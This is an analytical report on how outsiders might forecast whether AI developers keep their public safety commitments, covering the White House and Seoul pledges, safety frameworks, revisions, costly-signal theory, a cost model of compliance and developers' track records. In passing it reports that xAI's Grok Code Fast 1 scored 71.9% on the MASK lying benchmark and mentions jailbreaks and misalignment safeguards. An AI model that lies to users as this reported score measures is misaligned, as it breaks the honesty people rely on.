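# Ex ante indicators of whether an AI developer will keep its safety commitments

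## Safety commitments and what counts as keeping one

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will handle severe risks from its models. Developers have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to add safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, to publish what they find and, in some cases, to stop work until the safeguards are ready. Companies usually write these promises down when they are easy to keep. They have to act on them months or years later, possibly during a product launch.

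Regulators, investors and others who rely on an AI developer's safety promise want to know how likely the developer is to keep it when doing so becomes inconvenient. An *ex ante indicator* is a feature that an outside grader can observe before the promise comes due and use to forecast whether the developer will keep it. Six candidates are the developer's track record, how specific the promise's triggers are, the cost of compliance relative to revenue, the independence of the developer's governance, verification by outsiders, and how firmly law, contract or the company's charter binds the developer. To test any of them, a grader needs a list of promises and a rule for deciding which ones developers kept.

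### Four kinds of commitment

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the full list, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promise to publish a report for every significant new model is easy to check, but the promises to "work toward" sharing information and to "prioritize" research on societal risks are hard to break. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations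 on substantially the same issues came into force, so a grader working in 2026 has to decide whether that has happened. The commitments did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as reporters pointed out in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Outside researchers ended up checking the companies' compliance, and their findings appear in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

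The second set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more signed later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which mostly commits signatories to making further commitments. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, to set thresholds beyond which it would judge a risk intolerable, and to adhere to both. Signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The text allows their approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that they explain the changes in public.

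AI developers make their most specific safety promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Other examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight include conditions for halting its development.

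California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept similar duties, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project. The developers still choose most of the content. Two of them have two frameworks each. OpenAI introduced a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework in May 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Gallagher considers the compliance document significantly thinner. Saying that either developer "followed its framework" is therefore ambiguous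 unless the grader names the framework.

### The if-then form

Many of the promises in these frameworks pair a condition with a response. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives an example: if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

The *capability* is the dangerous thing the model might be able to do, here coaching the novice. The *trigger* is the condition that brings the promise into force, often a test result in practice. The *required safeguard* is what the developer must then have in place. In the primer's fuller version, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain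 them. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy or even store the model until it can. This kind of promise to stop is called a *pause commitment*.

Capability and trigger differ because nobody can test the capability directly. The ideal experiment would be to give novices a model and basic equipment and see whether they produced a weapon. Developers mostly test the model on something easier, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails these questions would probably fail the harder task too, so a poor score is reassuring. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability, so a cautious developer sets the trigger early, at signs that the capability is near. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers doing roughly this in 2025. They could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold,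 so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### Seven outcomes

Suppose a developer promises that before it releases any model that scores above 60% on a hacking test, an outside team will examine the model and the developer will publish the team's report. Seven things can happen next.

| Outcome | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Kept | The model scores 65%. The outside team examines it, and the developer publishes the report before release. |
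| Kept late | The model scores 65%. The developer releases it and publishes the team's report six weeks afterwards. |
| Reinterpreted | The model scores 65%. The developer skips the examination, arguing that the promise covers chatbots and this is a coding tool. |
| Revised away | The developer expects its next model to pass 60% and raises the line to 80% before testing it. |
| Broken | The model scores 65%. The developer releases it without an examination and offers no argument that the promise did not apply. |
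| Undisclosed | The developer releases the model without publishing its score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise applied. |
| Untested | The developer's best model scores 40%. |

An untested promise must not count as kept. The developer with the 40% model has only done what a careless developer would also have done, so its conduct is no evidence of what it would do at 65%. The most demanding promises tend to stay untested longest, because they apply only to capabilities that no model has yet. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already had a level named "critical", at which the company promised to halt further development until it had reduced the risk. That promise was tested in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra, and paused some work. *OpenAI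 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company went on to rate Astra critical for cybersecurity and planned to give only a limited group of testers access to the model's full capabilities. A grader who had marked the promise "kept" in 2025 would have been guessing. Graders now have conduct to score, although the score also depends on whether OpenAI's safeguards met its framework's standard for critical models.

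The Midas Project uses a coarser scheme, for failures only. Gallagher sorts them into evading, ignoring and changing the rules:

- **Evading.** In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity. On the Midas Project's reading, that rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone over long periods. The same month Google shipped a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and pointed to safety evaluations of the older model.
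- **Ignoring.** In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.
- **Changing.** Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

Evading corresponds only roughly to "reinterpreted", ignoring to "broken" and changing to "revised away". The xAI case, for example, is a reinterpretation because xAI argued that its threshold did not apply to a model for coding, however weak the argument. The scheme also has no category for kept promises, so it cannot provide a *base rate*, the share of comparable promises that developers keep.

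Reinterpreted promises are hard to score because readers can disagree about what the text requires. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that OpenAI's wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex case was not ambiguous, but no independent body existed to settle the matter before release. Scoring every such case as broken punishes developers for real ambiguity, some of which is unavoidable in rules about models that do not exist yet, while scoring them all as kept rewards vague drafting. One solution is to show the promise to readers who do not know what the developer did and ask them what it required.

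Revisions are also hard to judge because the rules can allow them. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, so a developer may drop a safeguard from its framework and still honour what it signed in Seoul, as long as it explains the change. Some revisions are improvements, for instance when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. But a grader who compares conduct only with the text in force on the day will miss a developer that removes a commitment before acting against it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, and a developer can comply with its newest version while doing what an older one forbade. A grader making a forecast therefore needs to use the text in force at that time, then check whether a later revision weakened the promise and how close the trigger was when the revision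 was made.

In a small sample, these scoring choices can affect the result more than the developers' conduct does. Suppose developers made twenty promises: six kept on time, two kept late, two reinterpreted, three revised away, one openly broken, two with undisclosed outcomes and four untested. A grader who counts only the openly broken promise as a failure will report that developers kept 95% of their promises. A grader who excludes the undisclosed and untested promises will report that they kept eight of the remaining fourteen, or 57%. If that grader also counts late promises as failures, the figure falls to 43%.

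### Strictness, adherence and visibility

People often confuse three questions about a commitment: whether it is strict enough, whether the developer will keep it, and whether outsiders could tell if the developer did. Vagueness makes all three harder to answer. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), vague commitments make it difficult to predict what companies will decide, judge whether their planned responses are adequate, and determine whether they have kept their word.

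Published ratings of frameworks mainly measure how strict they are. The same study scored twelve frameworks and found that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would score only 54%, which was still triple the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly reports that five large developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. Low ratings do not imply that a developer will break its promises, since weak promises are, if anything, easier to keep. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the framework's requirements are easy to meet.

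*Adherence* means doing what the developer committed to do, whether or not that makes the model safe. The six indicators forecast only adherence, so a developer could receive a high forecast even if its framework protects nobody.

Scarce public information limits how well a grader can judge whether developers keep their commitments. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, in part because of this scarcity and the lack of a standard outside audit. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, the company assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major releases since May. The Midas Project alleges a violation; OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law,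 and it did publish evaluations under its older framework. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI assigned the tiers, so a grader can record only "undisclosed". Such gaps probably make developers' records look better than they are, since a developer has more reason to disclose its actions when it has kept its promises.

### Ex ante and ex post

*Ex ante* means before the event and *ex post* means after it. A forecast can use only ex ante facts, such as the lack of a deadline in a developer's promise, which anybody could have seen by reading the promise beforehand. The fact that the developer published its test results three weeks late is ex post.

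Graders who look back over finished cases can easily mistake a coincidence for a predictor. Suppose eight developers made the same promise and four broke it. A grader looking for the reason can compare the companies on size, age, ownership, location, the wording of the promise and many other features. A feature unrelated to the outcome, and as likely to be present as absent at each company, would match all eight outcomes with probability 1/256. Given a hundred such features, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (255/256)^100, or about 32%. That feature would look like a perfect predictor, but it would do no better than a coin flip on a ninth developer. AI is close to this situation because only a dozen or so developers have published frameworks.

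Hindsight can also bias the measurements. A grader who knows that a developer abandoned a promise may be quicker to judge the promise vague or the developer's board weak. The usual protection is to define an indicator and its scale first, measure it from documents that predate the outcome, and only then look up what happened. Anyone choosing indicators in December 2026 can only partly do this, because they already know how the best-known cases turned out. An indicator deserves more trust if the argument for it does not depend on those cases, and if it also works on promises that were not used to choose it, such as those made by companies in other industries.

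## The proposed indicators and why each might predict compliance

Some of the reasoning behind the six indicators predates the failures described above, so hindsight did not shape it. It comes from a rubric for grading safety frameworks, published by three researchers in 2024, and from the theory of costly signals, which political scientists use to explain why governments believe some threats and promises and dismiss others.

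### The 2024 grading rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading a framework from A (gold standard) to F (substandard) on each of seven criteria, using 21 more specific indicators as a guide. The criteria fall into three groups. *Effectiveness* is whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the developer followed it, *adherence* is whether the developer will follow it, and *assurance* is whether outsiders can check either.

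In the rubric, effectiveness covers two criteria, credibility and robustness, and seven indicators. Someone forecasting adherence can ignore most of these indicators, but regular revision is relevant because a developer can use a revision to drop a promise. The rubric counts regular revision as a strength because knowledge of the risks keeps changing.

*Feasibility*, one of three criteria that deal with adherence, is whether the developer can do what it has promised. Graders consider how difficult the commitment is (including whether the technology exists and whether anyone else has managed it), whether the developer has competent staff, and whether it has committed enough time, money and people. A developer that cannot carry out a promise will fail to keep it, however good its intentions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling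 Policy v3* (2026). People generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers once its models reached certain capabilities. The company's leaders thought this could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development or restricting releases so heavily that the effect would be similar.

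*Compliance*, in the rubric's sense, is about whether staff will follow the framework when it is a chore. It has four indicators:

- **Ownership.** Is it clear who is responsible for carrying out each part?
- **Incentives.** Does the company reward people for following the framework and penalise them for ignoring it?
- **Monitoring.** Does the company track whether staff do what it promised, for example through drills and protected channels for whistleblowers?
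- **Oversight.** Does somebody supervise the work, ideally somebody who is not also doing it?

*Empowerment* means that those staff are in a position to succeed. One indicator is access to resources, which differs from the resources the company has committed, since a testing team may have a budget and still wait weeks for approval to spend it. The other is autonomy, meaning protection from people with competing interests, such as a product team with a launch date.

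The two assurance criteria are transparency and external scrutiny. Graders judge transparency by whether the commitments are clear and comprehensive and whether the developer gives its reasons for them. External scrutiny consists of expert review and implementation audits. Expert reviewers assess whether the framework would work, while auditors check whether the developer has put it into practice, so only the audits are directly relevant to adherence.

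The rubric covers some of the six indicators much better than others. External verification corresponds closely to its criterion of external scrutiny, and specific triggers would score well on clarity and comprehensiveness. Independence of governance overlaps with oversight and autonomy, although those criteria concern staff inside the company more than the people who control it. The rubric treats a track record only as evidence of competence, so a developer that has run many safety tests scores well even if it has broken promises. Feasibility includes whether the developer has the funds to comply, but not how much revenue it would lose by complying. The rubric almost entirely omits legal entrenchment.

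An outside grader would also struggle to score the adherence criteria. Public documents can show that a company has appointed someone to oversee its framework, but usually not whether the product team listens to that person. Alaga and colleagues suggest applying the rubric through surveys of experts, Delphi studies (in which experts discuss their grades and then revise them) or audits. They consider audits especially useful for the three adherence criteria, which are feasibility, compliance and empowerment, because auditors can see confidential documents and interview staff.

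The paper acknowledges other weaknesses in its rubric. Many criteria rest on abstract concepts, so two graders could reasonably give different marks, particularly in the middle of the scale. The rubric also has no weights, though the criteria are unlikely to matter equally, so the paper advises against a single overall grade. It does suggest a possible formula for one, which multiplies each group's score by a weight and then multiplies the three results together. These weights would not change how frameworks rank, because they would scale every framework's total by the same amount. Using the weights as exponents would fix this. Multiplying the scores is still useful, because a framework with a near-zero score for adherence could not make up for it elsewhere.

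Nobody had tested the rubric against what developers did. Only four companies had published frameworks when it appeared, so its grades were illustrated with five hypothetical ones. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B− for its safety frameworks, the best mark of nine developers, five months after the company had dropped its pause commitment. The index also reports that even the industry's leaders are retreating from earlier commitments. This gives some reason for caution about using grades to predict compliance, because a developer can evidently get a good grade for its current framework soon after retreating from an older one.

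### Costly signals

Developers have much the same reason to make a safety promise whether or not they intend to keep it, because they want customers, employees and regulators to trust them. A *costly signal*, by contrast, is an act or statement that is believable because it would be damaging to someone who did not mean it.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI. It describes four mechanisms from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts signals by when the sender incurs the loss and whether its size depends on what the sender does afterwards.

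| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does following through change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes. Only a sender that backs down pays. | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes. Following through recovers some of the cost. | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

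Reducible costs are the least intuitive. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters cost money immediately, but they would make a war less damaging, so the government's threat to fight becomes more believable. Similarly, a developer that pays for interpretability research before it has to might make its promised safety checks cheaper to carry out later.

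Some signals change what the developer will want to do later, and others don't. Suppose being trusted is worth $100 million to a developer and keeping its promise will cost $40 million. A developer that means to keep the promise would spend up to $60 million on a signal. A bluffing developer saves the $40 million, so it would spend up to $100 million. An upfront expense therefore can't distinguish the two, unless the sincere developer can send the signal for less or also values safety for its own sake. But if breaking the promise is certain to cost more than $40 million, even the bluffer does better by keeping it.

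Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make a similar argument about how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk and installment costs are poor ways to do so, because an aggressive state would willingly bear them and wait to act. Costs that depend on later conduct are more promising if they are large enough. Their analysis assumes far higher stakes than a company's product launch, so it probably understates what upfront spending can reveal about a developer. Still, it gives a grader a reason to put more weight on penalties for breach than on money already spent.

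In one of CSET's examples of an installment cost, Anthropic may have lost revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. The delay was evidence about what the company's leaders valued at the time. But once Claude was on sale, Anthropic could not recover any lost revenue whatever it did next, so the loss gave it no extra reason to delay a later model.

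Patell and Guest identify two further problems that carry over to companies. In what they call a *power shift*, the sender's position changes so much that an old penalty no longer matters. A fine fixed in dollars may worry a start-up but be trivial to the same company after a few years of growth. In a *type shift*, the sender's intentions change because new people take over or the same people come to want something else. A signal that was honest in 2023 may be weak evidence about a company whose leadership has changed since.

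Direct evidence for the theory is limited. Quek ran four survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The cost of the signal was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments didn't test whether participants' judgments were accurate, which is what a grader needs to know.

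### A model of keeping, breaking and revising

A simple decision model can illustrate what each indicator contributes. It borrows from the economic analysis of law enforcement that began with Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In that analysis, deterrence is roughly the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as much as a certain fine of $100.

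Suppose that a promise has come due and a purely self-interested developer has three options. It can keep the promise, at a cost of C, and receive some private benefit B, such as finding a fault before customers do. It can break the promise and hope that nobody notices. If p is the chance that somebody detects the breach, L the legal penalty and R the loss of reputation, the expected cost of a breach is p(L + R). Or it can openly revise the promise, at a cost of V, which includes public criticism and the anger of employees who believed in the old version. The developer chooses the cheapest option, so it complies when

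C − B ≤ min[p(L + R), V].

Suppose a developer promises to let an outside team examine each model before release. Complying costs $50 million, mostly in delayed sales, and brings $10 million in benefits, for a net cost of $40 million. A breach has a 50% chance of being discovered and would then cost $20 million in penalties and $100 million in lost reputation, so its expected cost is $60 million. Revising the promise would cost $80 million. The developer keeps its promise because complying costs less than breaching or revising it. The table shows what happens when revising the promise becomes cheaper or keeping it becomes more expensive.

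| Situation | Net cost of complying | Expected cost of a breach | Cost of revising | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40m | $60m | $80m | Keep |
| Revision becomes cheap | $40m | $60m | $30m | Revise |
| Compliance becomes expensive | $70m | $60m | $80m | Break |
| Both | $70m | $60m | $30m | Revise |

In both of the last two rows, the developer does not intend to pay the $70 million. It breaks the promise and risks the consequences when revision is expensive, but changes the promise instead when revision is cheap.

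Stronger enforcement does not make a developer keep a commitment when revising it is already the cheapest option. If outsiders were certain to detect a breach, its expected cost would rise from $60 million to $120 million, but the developer in the last row would still revise for $30 million. Under the model, developers that can revise their promises cheaply will therefore rarely breach them openly, even if they keep few of the demanding ones.

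Anthropic's pause commitment, which was in the first version of its policy according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, roughly fits this pattern. Karnofsky thought honouring the old policy might eventually mean a pause of years, which would make C enormous. V was much smaller. He expected the change to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments.

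V depends partly on how the developer writes its promise. When METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, it suggested an *escape clause*, a term that would let a developer carry on if its rivals were rushing ahead. A developer using the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe. Few companies would want to make that announcement, so the condition would discourage them from using the clause. An escape clause without such a condition brings V close to zero. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, recommends a different conditional promise for measures that are costly and ineffective for one developer to take alone. The developer commits to act if it gets assurance that every other leading developer will too. C would then be lower when the developer had to act, because fewer customers could leave for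 a less careful rival.

### Where each indicator enters

Each of the six indicators affects at least one term in the model.

| Indicator | Main terms | Why it might predict compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Past track record | R, V | A developer known for keeping its word has more reputation to lose by breaking or withdrawing a promise. |
| Specificity of triggers | p, V | Outsiders can recognise a breach of a precise promise, and can see when the developer weakens it. |
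| Cost of compliance relative to revenue | C − B | The developer has less to gain by escaping a cheap promise. |
| Independence of governance | B, V | Directors with a duty beyond profit may count benefits to the public, and may refuse to approve a revision. |
| External verification | p | An outside checker can find breaches that the public would miss. |
| Legal entrenchment | L, V | Law, contract or a charter can punish a breach and make the promise harder to withdraw. |

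A developer's track record also reflects the combined effect of all its incentives, including those an outsider cannot measure, such as how much its executives fear embarrassment. This is probably the best argument for the indicator, but it holds only if the new promise resembles the old ones. Keeping ten easy promises reveals little about whether a developer will keep one that requires it to give up a major release.

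Specificity can make a promise either more or less likely to be kept. A precise trigger makes a breach easier to prove, which raises p, but it also prevents the developer from satisfying the promise with a token effort, which raises C. Reinterpreting a promise can be modeled as a breach with an excuse, which vague wording supplies. Precise promises may therefore be broken or revised more often than vague ones, yet still change developers' behavior more.

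Revenue does not appear in the formula, and its effect depends on what compliance involves. As a company grows, a fixed bill for testing becomes easier to afford, but a delayed launch becomes more expensive because each week of delay loses more sales. A grader who divides every cost by revenue would miss this difference.

The effects of external verification and legal penalties depend on each other because p multiplies L. A heavy fine doesn't deter a breach that nobody can detect, and even perfect detection achieves little if no consequence follows. Adding up separate scores for the two would miss this interaction. A law that punishes breaches but lets a developer rewrite its own framework raises L but leaves V unchanged.

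Raising p may be particularly hard in AI. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage notes that revealing the information needed to show that a system is safe may compromise security, privacy or trade secrets. One remedy he discusses is a neutral auditor who confirms a claim without releasing the evidence behind it. Another is to pay whistleblowers who expose false claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Paying whistleblowers could raise p even at companies that refuse auditors, since employees already know what happened. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* also recommends that future commitments be clearly defined and publicly verifiable.

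### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that developers care only about their own interests. Some of the people who run them also care about safety, and they may keep a promise that the formula predicts they will break. Sincere concern for safety can also lead people to revise a promise. Karnofsky supported dropping the old commitments because he thought that slowing down alone would not make the world safer, and that rigid promises can bind a company to measures that turn out to be mistaken. He had spent about a year pushing for the change, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but his argument is reasonable. From outside, a company that revises a promise because it was misguided looks much like one that revises it because it became burdensome. A grader could include sincere concern in B, but nobody can measure that concern, so the grader could then adjust B afterwards to explain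 any decision.

A company also consists of teams with their own priorities. Karnofsky says Anthropic needed help from many teams to make its models robust to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. He believes the company would not have made its models as robust without something like its policy, which gave those teams a common goal. If he is right, a promise can change a developer's conduct even when the developer is free to withdraw it, because staff can use it to settle disagreements. The rubric partly covers this effect in its questions about ownership and autonomy, but the formula leaves it out.

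Finally, developers can break promises by mistake. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some people at Anthropic thought that the security standard the company was working towards covered theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access to the model weights, while others thought it did not. Staff who misunderstand a standard can fall short of it without anyone choosing to. Clearer wording or an outside audit might prevent that kind of failure, but higher penalties would do little to prevent it.

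## Past track record

The simplest way to forecast whether a developer will keep a promise is to look at how often it kept earlier ones. Comparing developers fairly requires promises that many of them made in the same words and that have since come due. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 come closest to meeting these conditions.

### The White House scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored sixteen companies: the fifteen that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three: whether a company stores the weights securely, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a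 point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues doubt the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups signed more than fifteen months before the scoring. They suspect the commitments were already a better fit with the first group's normal business.

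| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

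The last row has two figures because the paper's abstract and its detailed scores differ. The abstract reports an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. The overall average of 53% includes Palantir's three points, so 23% is probably correct.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights well and keep the details secret, partly because publishing them might help a thief. Nobody outside a company can therefore tell whether a zero reflects a broken commitment or one kept without public evidence.

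Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they don't make audio or image models and had nothing to mark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. Vague wording also helped companies. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material.

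A different grader might have reached different scores. A year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said most were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He said OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws excluded flaws in its models, even though the commitment covered them. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to five months newer, gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment. OpenAI may have changed its programme in the meantime, or the graders may have read the commitment differently.

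### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are a clearer test because they set a deadline for a specific document. Signatories were to produce a safety framework by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

| What the signatory did | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published one in early 2025, in most cases just before the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia |
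| Published a draft at the deadline and a full version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published a related document that was not a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The last two rows come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. All three Chinese signatories are in the bottom row, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

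On this count, twelve of the twenty signatories eventually did what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter standard to the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B−, for Anthropic. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had each published something, so the Midas Project evidently counted incomplete frameworks as failures, as well as missing ones.

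xAI's case is the hardest to score. It had a draft on time, but a draft doesn't commit a company to much. xAI (2025) dated its full framework 20 August, and even that version describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". "Kept late" is about the most generous reading.

### Weakened promises by 2026

By the summer of 2026, several developers had frameworks old enough to have gone through major revisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best. The index had six areas and 37 indicators but no fixed weights, so each expert decided what mattered most. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth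 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment that February. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had also backslid. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". All four companies had also reversed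 earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. That is a reason to treat the grades as one informed group's opinion. The finding about pause pledges depends less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

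### The 2024 scores as a forecast

If a track record predicts compliance, the companies that scored well on the White House commitments at the end of 2024 should have kept more of their promises afterwards. The Seoul deadline allows a small test of this, because seven companies in the White House study had signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework when the scoring period ended. From highest to lowest score, they were Microsoft (73%), Amazon and Meta (67% each), IBM (53%), Nvidia (50%), Cohere (43%) and Inflection (37%). All except IBM and Inflection published a framework in 2025.

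Pairing each of the five companies that published a framework with each of the two that didn't gives ten pairs. The company that published had the higher score in eight of them, compared with an average of five if scores were unrelated to publishing. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a result at least this good would occur by chance 4 times in 21, or 19% of the time. Publishing a framework is also a fairly easy promise to keep.

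The second, harder test is whether developers left their commitments intact when they revised their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Five of the developers also have White House scores, and the table shows the largest revision each of these five made after 2024.

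| Developer | White House score | Revision | Commitments in the older version | Weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Beta to version 2 | 41 | 30 (73%) |
| Anthropic | 80% | Version 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 (81%) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% | Version 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 (52%) |
| Microsoft | 73% | First version to 2026 version | 40 | 9 (23%) |
| Meta | 67% | Version 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 (22%) |

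The developers with the best scores in 2024 later weakened the largest share of their commitments. The rank correlation between a developer's 2024 score and the share of commitments it weakened is 0.9, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

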